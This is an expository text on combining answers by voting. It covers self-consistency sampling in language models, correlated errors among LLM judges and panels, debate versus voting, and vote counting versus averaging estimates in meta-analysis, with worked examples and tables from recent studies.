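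Conversely, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that a vote can succeed even if the model is right in only 30% of runs, provided its wrong answers are diverse. If each of fourteen wrong answers has a 5% chance per run, a vote over 40 runs is right about 98% of the time. The guide's claim that accuracy keeps rising with the number of samples is true for such questions, but not for the one in the table.

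A benchmark mixes both kinds of question, so voting can raise average accuracy while lowering accuracy on most questions. For example, a model might have a 20% chance of giving the right answer on six out of ten questions, with a wrong answer more likely, and a 55% chance on the other four. A single run would be right 34% of the time on average. A vote over a very large number of runs would get almost exactly those four questions right, raising average accuracy to about 40%, but the chance of a right answer on the other six would fall from 20% to nearly zero.

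Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, found this pattern with two small models on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. Voting over 64 samples raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B from 34.2% to 36.9% and that of Llama-3-8B from 27.3% to 31.3%, but it lowered the chance of a right answer on 57% of the questions for Qwen and 66% for Llama. Llama's result is less surprising because its single answers were barely better than guessing. Overall accuracy rose because gains of up to 70 percentage points on a few questions outweighed the many losses.

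All runs of a model share its tendency to be right or wrong on a given question, so their votes are strongly correlated across a whole benchmark. Li and Hai found that samples from one model make almost identical errors, as the next section describes.

### Smaller gains for newer models

Most tests of self-consistency on models from 2025 found gains of a few percentage points at most. In *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, Loo (2025) sampled up to 20 solutions from Google's Gemini 2.5 models. The smaller model, Flash-Lite, gained 0.4 percentage points on questions that require combining facts from several documents. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 98% with one solution to 99.6% with fifteen. This removed four fifths of the remaining errors but took about fifteen times the computation. The test is only a rough guide to voting, because the difference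 amounts to at most eight problems and the final answer was chosen by a second model rather than by counting votes.

In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) tested eight reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering, on the American law school admission test. Voting over five answers had no meaningful effect compared with taking a single answer. The strongest models had little room to improve, since OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 already got about 98% of 1,037 questions right with one answer.

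The AIMO, a series of mathematics contests for AI systems, shows a similar shift. According to *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), the 2024 winner voted over 48 solutions per problem and solved 29 of 50 problems. The 2025 winner generated 64 solutions per problem and solved 34. In 2026, the paper's own entry solved 42 with eight votes and a model with no extra training for the contest.

Newer models make fewer errors for a vote to correct, but the errors that remain may be harder to correct. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) separated the two effects by running Alibaba's Qwen3 models with and without a chain of thought, keeping everything else about each model the same. Althoubi collected eight answers to each of 1,171 problems from five benchmarks and measured how often two wrong answers to the same problem matched. Voting works less well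 when wrong answers match, and reasoning raised the rate in all ten comparisons across benchmarks and model sizes. For the 8-billion-parameter model, it rose from 38% to 51% on MATH-500 and from 65% to 77% on GPQA.

But reasoning also makes mistakes rarer. The share of problems on which fewer than half of a model's answers were right fell from 37% to 14% on average. In a wider comparison of eight models on MATH-500, going from one answer to eight raised accuracy by 1.1 points with reasoning and 3.5 without. Voting removed a quarter of single-answer errors in both cases, so the gain was smaller with reasoning because there were fewer errors to remove.

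Althoubi also tried weighting each answer by some measure of confidence. Weighting did not beat the plain vote by a statistically significant margin in any of the 280 combinations of method, model and benchmark. The two votes chose the same answer 98.5% of the time.

### Voting and verifying

Repeated sampling is far more powerful when a verifier, such as a program's tests or a proof checker, can recognise a right answer. It then doesn't matter which answer is most frequent, because one correct sample is enough. If each run is right with probability p, at least one of N runs is right with probability

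1 − (1 − p)^N

On the question where the right answer has a 40% chance, at least one of five runs gives it 92% of the time, while a vote among the five is right 45% of the time. A model that solves a problem in 1% of its runs has a 95% chance of solving it at least once in 300 runs, but a vote over those runs would almost certainly fail.

The verifier has to be more accurate when right answers are rarer. About three of those 300 runs will be right and 297 wrong. A verifier that accepts every right answer and 5% of wrong ones will pass about three right answers and 15 wrong ones, so an answer picked at random from those it accepts will be right only about one time in six.

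In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) compared voting with verifying on 150 competition problems, using three open reasoning models. A vote over 16 samples was right 78.4% of the time, and at least one sample was right 87.7% of the time. A perfect verifier could therefore have raised accuracy by about 9 points at most, because no sample was right in the remaining 12% of cases.

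They then had each model answer eight more times and replaced the original vote only if enough of the new answers agreed on something else. More reasoning by the same model rarely changed the result, and never did when at least seven of the eight new answers had to agree, as one would expect if the model's mistakes were stable. Asking the model to write programs that compute the answer worked better. When six of eight programs had to agree, replacing the vote corrected 2.6 wrong answers per 100 cases and made no correct answers wrong. When five had to agree, it corrected 2.8 and made 0.7 correct answers wrong. Running a program does not fully verify an answer, since the program can run without errors and still solve the wrong problem.

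### Polling without a verifier

Many questions of fact have no such check. In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) asked whether polling can replace one. They released the paper in February 2026 and presented it that July at ICML, a machine-learning conference, under the title *Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning*.

They used five open-weight models, which anyone can download, with between 4 and 235 billion parameters. For each yes-or-no question they drew 25 samples per model at a temperature of 0.7 and another 25 at 1.0. They also asked the models how confident they were and what share of language models would answer yes. With these replies they tested five rules: the majority vote, the single most confident answer, a confidence-weighted vote, a vote weighted by predicted popularity, and the surprisingly popular rule. The table gives the average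 accuracy of the models at a temperature of 1.0, in percent. (The commonsense average leaves out the smallest model, for which they gave no figures.)

| Questions | One sample | Majority | Most confident | Confidence-weighted | Popularity-weighted | Surprisingly popular |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual (BoolQ, 100) | 72 | 74 | 72 | 74 | 72 | 74 |
| Commonsense (Com2Sense, 100) | 64 | 46 | 48 | 46 | 44 | 50 |
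| Forecasts of later events (100) | 51 | 50 | 52 | 51 | 49 | 50 |
| Expert (Humanity's Last Exam, 35) | 20 | 19 | 16 | 16 | 19 | 19 |

No rule consistently beat a single sample. The models' stated confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right, and it tracked agreement with other samples almost as closely as it tracked correctness. The models were much better at predicting how others would vote than at telling which answer was true.

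With 100 questions per benchmark, each accuracy has a margin of error of about nine points, so the experiment could easily miss gains as small as those Althoubi measured. The prompts also asked for only a yes or no, whereas self-consistency relies on models generating different chains of reasoning.

The large drop on the commonsense questions is suspicious. The 120-billion-parameter model's majority answer was right on 41% of them, while its single samples were right on 65%. For that to happen, the samples must have been split fairly evenly on most of the questions that the majority got wrong. Evenly split votes should often come out differently at another temperature, but on this benchmark the most frequent answer changed in only 1.5% of cases. Part of the drop may come from how the experiment handled unreadable replies or tied votes, since it counted a tie as "false".

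The most frequent answer differed between the two temperatures in 2.9% of cases across all four benchmarks. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues conclude that temperature changes the wording of a response more than the answer it gives. This follows mathematically when a model answers in one word, because temperature moves the probabilities of "yes" and "no" closer together or further apart but never reverses their order. A higher temperature can change which answer is most probable only if the model reasons first.

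The result for Humanity's Last Exam needs the most caution. The exam's compilers tested candidate questions on leading models and rejected those the models answered correctly. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so this filter favoured questions on which models lean towards that answer. That helps explain why accuracy was far below the 50% that guessing would give.

On these questions, the surprisingly popular signal usually favored the wrong answer, and choosing the opposite answer was right 80% of the time. (An appendix mentions large gains for the rule on this benchmark, but they don't appear in the accuracy figures.) Reversing the ordinary majority would have worked just as well, so we can learn little about the rule from this result. On the other benchmarks, the reversed signal did no better than chance. It is also unclear how repeated samples of one model would contain the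 informed minority that the rule relies on.

In another test, which had no right answers, Denisov-Blanch and colleagues showed the models 10,000 strings of random characters and told them to pick A, B, C or D. Pairs of models agreed more often than they would by chance, with a correlation of up to 0.35, so shared factual knowledge cannot be the only reason models agree.

### Agreement as a sign of correctness

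Even if a vote doesn't improve the answer, its margin might indicate how far to trust it, as with Poisson's juries. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) tested this with 265,000 answers that 53 participants in a graduate computer science course collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models. They sampled each question 50 times, taking the questions from GPQA and from AIME, a mathematics contest whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. The share of samples that agreed always correlated positively with whether the majority was right, but the correlation was only between 0.20 and 0.59, where 1 is perfect.

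Agreement among samples was most misleading for the largest model, GPT-4.1. On GPQA, an average of 89% of its samples agreed, compared with 82% for the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, but its majority was right slightly less often (48% against 52%). When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed, the majority was still wrong 48% of the time. If the samples had been independent jurors, each right only 60% of the time, a 40-to-10 majority would have been wrong about once in 200,000 verdicts.

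Some of the agreement came from the order of the options. When Ding shuffled them on 48 questions, GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy fell from 50% to 29%, and both models tended to avoid option D regardless of which answer was right. That sample is small. The main data are also limited because participants wrote their own prompts, nobody recorded the exact model versions, and some questions may have wrong answer keys. Ding later repeated the comparison with recorded versions, and the larger model again gave more consistent answers but was no more accurate. None of the GPT-4.1 models is a reasoning model.

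On other questions, agreement is a better sign that an answer is right. In Althoubi's experiment, a randomly chosen right answer from the Qwen3 models had more agreement than a randomly chosen wrong one 92–96% of the time on MATH-500, and 80–89% of the time on the other four benchmarks. Agreement was much less informative for Bahuguna's two small models on GPQA. When at least three quarters of Llama's samples agreed, the majority answer was right 29% of the time, no more often than when agreement was low.

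A signal can also be informative and still miss most errors. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, put 800 finance questions to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. They mostly changed the question between repeats in ways that should not affect the model's competence, such as rewording it or reordering the options. They report that answers that stayed largely the same were wrong 6% of the time, and answers that varied were wrong 34% of the time. But because 90% of answers stayed largely the same, that group contained 60% of all the errors. In more than three quarters of those errors, the model gave the identical wrong answer to every version.

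Agreement is more dependable as a way to save money by deciding when to stop sampling. In Ding's simulation, a rule that stops once a consensus has formed used an average of 20 samples instead of 50, with no increase in errors. The rule only has to predict the result of the full vote, which can be predicted from the early samples whether or not the majority is right.

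## Voting among different language models

Repeated runs of one chatbot share its consistent mistakes, so a vote among them can remove only random ones. A panel of models from different companies looks more promising, because the companies use different data and training methods and their models might therefore fail on different questions. Researchers can check this using public leaderboards, which record the option each model chose on each question.

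### How often models share mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. It used two datasets. One, from the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, has the answers of 349 models to 12,032 questions. The other, from Stanford's HELM, has the answers of 71 models to 14,042 questions. Models that picked wrong options at random would match 13% of the time on Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, and 33% on HELM, where all have four. The actual averages were 42% and 60%.

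Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 both missed about 22% of the HELM questions, and on 99.9% of those they gave the same wrong answer. Kim and colleagues know of no published connection between the two. The models almost certainly have a common origin, because they made some three thousand identical mistakes, and the same reasoning exposed the copying bookstores.

Accurate language models are more likely than weak ones to make the same mistakes. On HELM, when two models of average accuracy are both wrong, they give the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If each is one standard deviation more accurate than average, the figure is about 74%. Having the same maker adds only 2 percentage points. On Hugging Face, having the same maker adds 7 points and sharing a base architecture adds 8, while higher accuracy adds 5.

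Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that corrects for accuracy. Two good models often agree simply because both are usually right, so the measure compares their agreement with what independent models would show:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two models answer questions with four options, and one is right 80% of the time and the other 70%. If they answered independently, they would agree on the right option 56% of the time and on the same wrong option 0.2 × 0.3/3 = 2% of the time, or 58% in total. If they actually agree 75% of the time, their similarity is (0.75 − 0.58)/(1 − 0.58) = 0.40. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. Similarity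 rose strongly with accuracy on both benchmarks they used.

Both studies assume that independent models would spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. But exam writers choose wrong options to be tempting, so even students who had never met would pick the same wrong answers more often than that. Accurate models also mostly miss hard questions, including some with a faulty answer key, which could make their errors look more alike. Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity on harder questions, so difficulty doesn't explain the trend. A wrong option still wins the vote if most of the panel chooses it, whether the question or the models' training made it tempting.

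Shared mistakes also distort the scores when one model grades another, a common practice. Suppose a judge is right on 80% of questions and the model it grades on 70%, with both right on 65% and both wrong on 15%. If they give the same wrong answer in 60% of the cases where both are wrong, and the judge accepts only answers that match its own, it marks 65 + 9 = 74% of the answers as correct, when 70% are. Kim and colleagues found that judges do overrate models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company. In an example from Goel and colleagues, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B graded the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as right 71% of the time and Meta's Llama-3.1-70B as right 67% of the time. On a multiple-choice version of the test, Qwen2.5-7B scored 41% and Llama-3.1-70B scored 51%.

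### Nine judges and about two votes

A panel of judges should reduce such favouritism if its members fail on different items. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how much the judges' errors overlap, using nine models from seven families: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. In the main test, a judge reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or leaves it open. A hundred people had labelled each item, and Kohli counted their most common label as correct.

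The nine judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39 on 1,000 items from the MNLI collection. The panel's effective number of votes is therefore 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39) = 2.2, and adding more such judges could not raise it above 2.6. All nine were wrong on the same 51 items, whereas nine independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one.

To find out how much independence would help, Kohli estimated how often each judge confuses one label with another. Kohli made separate estimates for items on which people largely agreed, partly agreed and disagreed, because some items are hard for everyone. Simulated judges who voted independently with these error rates reached a correct majority about 94% of the time, compared with 72.0% for the real panel. The table also covers three other tests: SNLI, which sets the same task with other sentences; AlphaNLI, where the judge picks the more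 plausible of two explanations; and RewardBench, where it picks the better of two chatbot responses.

| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average error correlation | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| Effective votes | 2.2 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Majority vote, % right | 72.0 | 77.7 | 88.7 | 92.7 |
| Dawid–Skene | 70.7 | 77.6 | 89.5 | 92.7 |
| Weights from known accuracy | 72.2 | 77.7 | 88.7 | 92.7 |
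| Weights from known correlations | 72.4 | 78.4 | 86.2 | 94.1 |
| Best single judge | 71.8 | 84.2 | 91.2 | 95.5 |
| Predicted for independent judges | 94.0 | 91.7 | 96.3 | 99.5 |

Kohli reports that established methods for combining votes close at most 11% of the gap between the real panel and the independent one, even when they use the answer key to set weights. That figure excludes weights based on correlations, which closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than a plain vote on AlphaNLI.

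Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels or raising the temperature did not help either, leaving the effective number of votes between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%. Removing a judge improved the panel's accuracy in six of nine cases. The largest gain, 1.3 points, came from dropping Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose errors closely matched those of Claude and GPT-4o.

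The comparison with the best single judge is unfair to the panel, because Kohli could identify that judge only by using the labels. The best judge was Qwen3-32B on MNLI and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SNLI and RewardBench, so a user without labels could easily have picked the wrong one. The average judge was right on 67.5% of the MNLI items, 4.5 points less than the panel. On SNLI, though, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 points, too much to come from picking the luckiest of nine judges on 1,000 items.

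People can reasonably disagree about which label is correct. Some would say that "a man plays guitar on a stage" implies that he is performing for an audience, and others would object that the hall may be empty. At least 80% of the hundred people agreed on only 179 of the 1,000 MNLI items. On 22 of the 51 items that every judge got "wrong", no label had the support of half the people, and across all 51 an average of 35% of them had chosen the panel's answer. Some of the judges' shared error is therefore reasonable disagreement with labels that had only narrow human support.

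Ambiguity can't be the whole explanation. On the 179 clear items, the panel still had only 2.7 effective votes. RewardBench's answer key doesn't come from a hundred people's votes, and its correlation was the highest of the four. Kohli also simulated panels of ten people by drawing from the human labels, and these had 5.8 effective votes on MNLI. But that comparison favors people, because their own majority serves as the answer key, so a mistake most of them share counts as correct.

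### Does a different maker help?

Li and Hai, whose normal model gave the limit on what large panels can achieve, also measured how language models vote on questions with undisputed answers. They had 28 models approve or reject 1,557 items: claims checked against evidence, solutions to maths problems, computer programs, and answers to questions that invite a common misconception. Half the maths solutions contained a planted arithmetic mistake, and 157 of the 357 programs contained a planted bug. Each model voted on each item once at a temperature of 0 and three times at 0.7, for a total of 174,384 votes.

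Runs of the same model had a median correlation (ρ) of 1.00, and voting among three of them barely helped. Open-weight models from different families had an average ρ of 0.58 on good items and 0.60 on bad ones. For voters who are right 80% of the time, a ρ of 0.6 corresponds to an error correlation r of about 0.37, close to the 0.39 that Kohli found on quite different tasks.

Different models supply some of the independence that repeated samples lack, but coming from different companies is a poor sign of it. In Kohli's panel, pairs from the same family had a correlation only 0.05 higher than pairs from different families, and the three most correlated pairs were all from different families, led by Claude and Gemini at 0.60. After adjusting for the models' ability and the type of task, Li and Hai could no longer tell whether belonging to the same family made any difference on bad items.

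Lower correlation may also be worth less than it seems. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, study how often two models both accept the same false claim. If the models accept false claims with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation r, this happens with probability

p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two models each accept 20% of false claims and their errors correlate at r = 0.36, both will accept the same false claim 9.8% of the time. Lowering r to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%, while lowering each model's error rate to 15% at the original r reduces it to 6.8%. A somewhat more accurate partner can therefore be a better choice than one whose errors are less correlated.

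One study tested whether pairing models from different families reduces shared errors, using 15 open-weight models from five families. It used probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity and predict whether a claim is true, rather than the models' written answers. With one kind of probe, pairing models across families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate at which both accepted a false claim fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, that rate was slightly higher across families (8.9% against 8.4%). The rate for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so the choice of pair matters far more than whether the two models come from different families.

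Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to expose some shared errors without an answer key. They put a claim and its opposite to two models separately, such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". If both models accept both claims, they have made a mistake together, because the claims can't both be true. For written answers, after a correction for the models' tendency to say yes, this check caught between 30% and 78% of the shared errors. It can't catch two models that both accept the false claim and reject the true one, because their answers are consistent.

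### Choosing how many votes to require

When a panel approves or rejects something, one kind of mistake may be much worse than the other. Releasing a faulty program, for example, can do far more harm than sending a sound one back for review. In such cases, the panel can require more than a simple majority for approval.

Suppose five independent judges each approve 80% of good programs and 25% of bad ones, the two kinds are equally common, and approving a bad program counts four times as much as rejecting a good one. Requiring three votes rejects 5.8% of good programs and approves 10.4% of bad ones, for a loss of 0.058 + 4 × 0.104 = 0.47. Requiring four votes rejects 26.3% of good programs but approves only 1.6% of bad ones, and the loss falls to 0.33. Requiring all five raises the loss to 0.68, because the panel then rejects two thirds of the good programs.

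Li and Hai compared three ways of setting the threshold, using half the items to estimate how the models vote and the other half to measure the loss. On their scale, a simple majority had an average loss of 60.25. Choosing the threshold by the costs, while treating the votes as independent, reduced this to 52.50. Also accounting for the measured correlations reduced it to 50.77. Most of the reduction, 7.75 of 9.48 units, came from weighing the costs.

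Estimating each model's approval rates is much easier than estimating the correlations between models. A panel of nine has 18 approval rates, one per model for good items and one for bad. A full account of the correlations needs another 72 numbers, because there are 36 pairs and each may behave differently on good and bad items. Both methods need some items with known answers that resemble the ones the panel will judge.

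### The average member and the best one

Whether voting seems to help depends heavily on what it is compared with. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models, without internet access, 305 multiple-choice questions with four options each. Gemini 3.1 Pro alone answered 90.5% correctly, compared with 84.3% for a vote among all 15 models. Manrique and colleagues conclude that majority voting doesn't help, because the models make the same mistakes. When several models missed a question, an average of 87% of them chose the same wrong option.

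The vote beat 11 of the 15 models and scored almost ten points above their average of 74.6%. It lost to the best model partly because it gave the same weight to the weakest, which was 57.7% accurate. Shared errors also lowered its accuracy a lot. A majority of 15 independent voters, each as accurate as the average model, would be right about 98% of the time.

Manrique and colleagues also report that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and infer that the group as a whole knows the answers but that no rule can recover them without an answer key. The figure can't support this, because if 15 people guessed blindly among four options, at least one would be right on 1 − 0.75^15 = 98.7% of questions. A few of the questions were also impossible to answer fairly, some because they asked about a document that the prompt did not include.

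Unlike in Kohli's test on MNLI, luck doesn't explain the best model's lead here, because Gemini 3.1 Pro was significantly more accurate than each of the other 14 models. Someone who had tested the models on a few hundred questions of Colombian law would have been right to use Gemini alone. Without such a test, the vote would have been a good choice, since a model picked at random would probably have been worse.

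This difference also explains some of the optimism about panels. Kohli reports that Pat Verga and colleagues, who popularised panels of language models as judges in 2024, found that a panel of several smaller models from different makers outperformed single large judges on six datasets. Kohli argues that this doesn't contradict the results for the nine judges, because Verga's team compared the panel with the average individual judge, which a panel naturally beats by cancelling out individual quirks.

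Labelled examples can be used for more than choosing a model or setting fixed weights. Kallem (2026), in *Learning to Trust the Crowd*, trained a separate program to predict which of three small models had answered a question correctly, using features such as how similar the three responses were, how coherent a verifier model found their reasoning, and each model's past accuracy on that type of question. On four benchmarks, the program beat the best of the three models by 4.6 points on average and the majority vote by 8.1 points. It was tested on only 200 questions per benchmark and trained on 800 others from each, so it is unclear whether it would work on unfamiliar kinds of question.

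### Numerical estimates and forecasts

Models' answers are easier to combine when they are numbers, because errors in opposite directions can cancel. In *Wisdom of the Machines*, Talebirad, Parsaee and colleagues (2026) asked three models that can read images (GPT-4o mini, Qwen2-VL-72B and Llama 3.2 11B) to estimate the weight of people, the weight of small objects and the price of products on Amazon. Each task used 100 pictures. The median of the three models' estimates was closer to the truth than 68% of individual estimates.

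Part of this result is guaranteed. The median of three guesses can never be the worst, because at least one of the others is always as far from the truth or further. Doing better than a typical guess is therefore a low bar. According to the paper's abstract, the panel outperformed any single model, but its results section shows that individual models sometimes had lower errors and that none was best on every task. These results support a more limited conclusion, that the median is a safe choice when nobody knows which model suits the task.

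Sampling one model repeatedly at different temperatures did not significantly improve on using each model once at a temperature of 0. Better information mattered more than either method. When the models saw a product's title as well as its picture, the average error of their median price estimate fell from 88% to 45%.

Forecasting was one of the first areas where panels of models seemed to match human crowds. Talebirad and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues compared the combined forecasts of twelve models with those of 925 people on 31 yes-or-no questions over three months. Schoenegger's team found no statistically significant difference, though with so few questions the test could rule out only a medium or large one. Averaging the human and machine forecasts worked better than showing the models the human median and letting them revise.

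A more recent test with live forecasts found almost no independence among three models. In *Unanimously Bullish*, Zhang (2026) recorded daily calls to buy or sell 24 large American stocks from Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek between February and November 2026. A call was correct if the stock had moved in the predicted direction about a month later. When all three models made a call on the same stock, they unanimously said "buy" 97% of the time in a calm market and 96% of the time after a fall in the market. Their errors had a correlation of 0.96, which made their three votes equivalent to 1.03 independent votes. Their majority was right 59.9% of the time, while a majority of three independent voters with the same individual accuracy would be right 64.9% of the time.

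The models could show this correlation without having made the same analysis. Any two forecasters who always say "buy" are right and wrong on the same days, whatever their reasons. The panel was right only seven to nine percentage points more often than the stocks rose, and most of those stocks were technology companies that Zhang had chosen to follow.

### Debate against voting

Models can vote separately, or they can read each other's arguments and then vote again. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) compared the two procedures on 1,189 questions from Kalshi, a market where people bet on events such as elections and sports results. The models had to decide from search results whether an event had happened, rather than forecast it, so that the market could pay the winners.

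The three models were DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.3 70B and an OpenAI model identified as GPT-5 nano in the thesis's text and GPT-4o in its tables. In the debate, each model answered, read the other two models' anonymous answers and reasoning, and answered again.

| Procedure | % correct |
|---|---|
| Best single model | 82.4 |
| Majority vote | 82.9 |
| Confidence-weighted vote | 83.4 |
| Vote after debate | 76.1 |

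The confidence-weighted vote got only 12 more questions right than the best single model. Three independent voters with the models' accuracy would have reached about 91%. The models' errors had correlations between 0.53 and 0.69, so their three votes were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones, and all three had read the same search results. The agreement among the models was more useful than the vote. They were unanimous and confident on 47% of the questions and got 97.9% of those right, so human reviewers could concentrate on the rest.

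Debate did much worse than voting, and the difference is far too large to be chance. On the questions that both procedures completed, the confidence-weighted vote was right and the debate wrong 117 times, and the reverse happened 37 times. All three models were less accurate after the debate than the weakest of them had been alone. Kota thinks a model with a confident but wrong argument persuaded models that had been right. Debate did better in a few categories. On 50 questions about companies, for example, it was right 68% of the time and the weighted vote 58%.

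Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *SLMJURY*, found a similar pattern among small models that judged whether solutions to problems were correct, given the reference answer. The best single judge, Microsoft's Phi-4, was right on 89.55% of 64,824 solutions. The best of ten three-member juries was right on 89.61%, or about 40 more solutions. The study also tested debates, in which three judges gave verdicts, criticised each other's reasoning and revised their verdicts for up to five rounds. No debate beat its strongest member working alone. The best team of copies of one model scored 0.8 points lower than its strongest member, and the best team of different models scored 3.3 points lower.

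Earlier studies found gains from debate. Kota cites an experiment by Yilun Du and colleagues in which a debate among three models raised accuracy in arithmetic from about 70% to 95%, and Laddha and colleagues mention work in which debate improved the grading of open-ended answers. Debate may suit arithmetic because models can check each step of one another's arguments, which favours the correct one. They can't check search results about a disputed event this way, so a persuasive mistake can spread as easily as a correct answer. Laddha and colleagues suggest a different reason for their own result, which is that judges have little to discuss when the verdict is only "correct" or "incorrect", so debate mainly conveys how confident each judge is.

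## Combining the findings of many studies

A body of research can also be treated as a panel, with each study counted as a vote on whether a treatment works. But studies also report the estimated size of the effect and the precision of that estimate, and a rule for combining them that ignores this information can fail even if every study is independent and honestly conducted.

### Counting significant results

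The crudest way to combine studies is vote counting. Viechtbauer (2016) describes the usual version, in which a reviewer sorts studies by whether their result is significantly positive, significantly negative or neither, and adopts the most common finding. A result is statistically significant if one at least that far from zero would occur less than 5% of the time when there is no effect.

If the effect is real and each study counts as a vote, the vote is correct when the study's result is significant. A study's competence is then its statistical power, the probability that it detects an effect that exists. Suppose a treatment improves some outcome by 0.3 standard deviations, and 21 teams each compare 50 treated people with 50 untreated ones. The teams' estimates vary by chance around 0.3, with a standard error of √(2/50) = 0.2. An estimate has to reach 1.96 × 0.2 = 0.39 to be significant,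 which happens 32% of the time.

A jury becomes less accurate as it grows if each member has only a 0.32 chance of being right. Likewise, when each study has a 0.32 chance of detecting a real effect, a majority of the 21 studies is significant only about 4% of the time, and a majority of 101 studies about 0.01% of the time. Larry Hedges and Ingram Olkin described this failure in 1980. Someone who counts significant results will conclude that the treatment does nothing, and further research will make them surer of it. Yet the average of the 21 estimates has a standard error of 0.2/√21 = 0.044, so it typically lies nearly seven standard errors from zero.

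The studies' votes contain good evidence, but requiring a majority is a mistake. A study has a 2.5% chance of finding a significant benefit when the treatment does nothing, and a 32% chance when the effect is 0.3. By Bayes' rule, each significant benefit therefore multiplies the odds of a 0.3 effect over no effect by 0.32/0.025 = 12.8, and each other result multiplies them by about 0.68/0.975 = 0.70. Three significant benefits among 21 studies shift the odds towards a real effect, and a rule that required three would be right about 98% of the time whether the effect was 0.3 or zero. However, setting that threshold means guessing the size of the effect beforehand and counting every study that anyone ran.

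### What reviewers may still count

The Cochrane Handbook, a standard guide to reviewing medical research, now rejects vote counting based on statistical significance. In the relevant chapter, *Synthesizing and presenting findings using other methods*, McKenzie and Brennan (2024) call it unacceptable. They imagine two studies with identical estimates, only one of which is large enough for its result to be significant. Vote counting would record them as one success and one failure. They also reject improvised rules, such as one review's practice of counting any difference above 10% as an effect when a study did not report significance.

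Counting directions is an accepted method when studies report too little for a better one. The reviewer records only whether each estimate favours the treatment, ignoring its size and statistical significance. This count satisfies Condorcet's competence condition almost automatically. If a study's errors are as likely to be high as low, its estimate falls on the correct side of zero more than half the time, however small the study is. In the example, it does so 93% of the time.

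A sign test then gives the probability that coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as the studies did. If 19 of the 21 studies favour the treatment, that probability is about 1 in 4,500. But the test counts a study of 20 people as much as one of 20,000, and it doesn't show whether the effect is large enough to matter.

McKenzie and Brennan also allow reviewers to combine P values, the probabilities of results at least as extreme as those observed if there is no effect. Fisher's method adds up the logarithms of the P values and multiplies the sum by −2. Three studies with one-sided P values of 0.10, none of them significant on its own, give a combined P value of 0.03. A significant combined result is evidence of an effect in at least one study, but it doesn't show how large or how common the effect is.

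Bushman and Wang (2009), in *Vote-Counting Procedures in Meta-Analysis*, would use vote counts only for studies that don't report enough to calculate an effect, and combine them with the estimates from the other studies. McKenzie and Brennan's warning about wording also applies to anyone who writes that "most studies found" an improvement, because they have counted votes, perhaps without noticing. The same is true of a language model that summarises research this way.

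### Averaging the estimates

A meta-analysis averages the estimates, giving more weight to the precise ones. The simplest version has four steps:

1. Put every study's result on the same scale, with its standard error.
2. Give each study the weight w = 1/(standard error)².
3. Multiply each estimate by its weight, add up the products and divide by the total weight.
4. Take 1/√(total weight) as the standard error of the average.

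These are the best weights for independent, unbiased forecasters, and they are closely related to log-odds weights. To compare an effect of size δ with no effect, a study with estimate y and standard error s adds

δ(y − δ/2)/s²

to the log odds. A study whose estimate is exactly half of δ adds nothing, like a voter who is right half the time. Halving a study's standard error quadruples what it adds. If the 21 estimates average 0.3, together they multiply the odds of a real effect by about 18 billion. Someone who knew only that seven of the 21 were significant would multiply the odds by about 360,000.

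The next example has three invented studies with conflicting results.

| Study | People | Estimate | Standard error | Significant | Weight, fixed effect | Weight, random effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0.60 | 0.20 | Yes | 17% | 29% |
| B | 100 | 0.50 | 0.20 | Yes | 17% | 29% |
| C | 400 | 0.10 | 0.10 | No | 67% | 41% |

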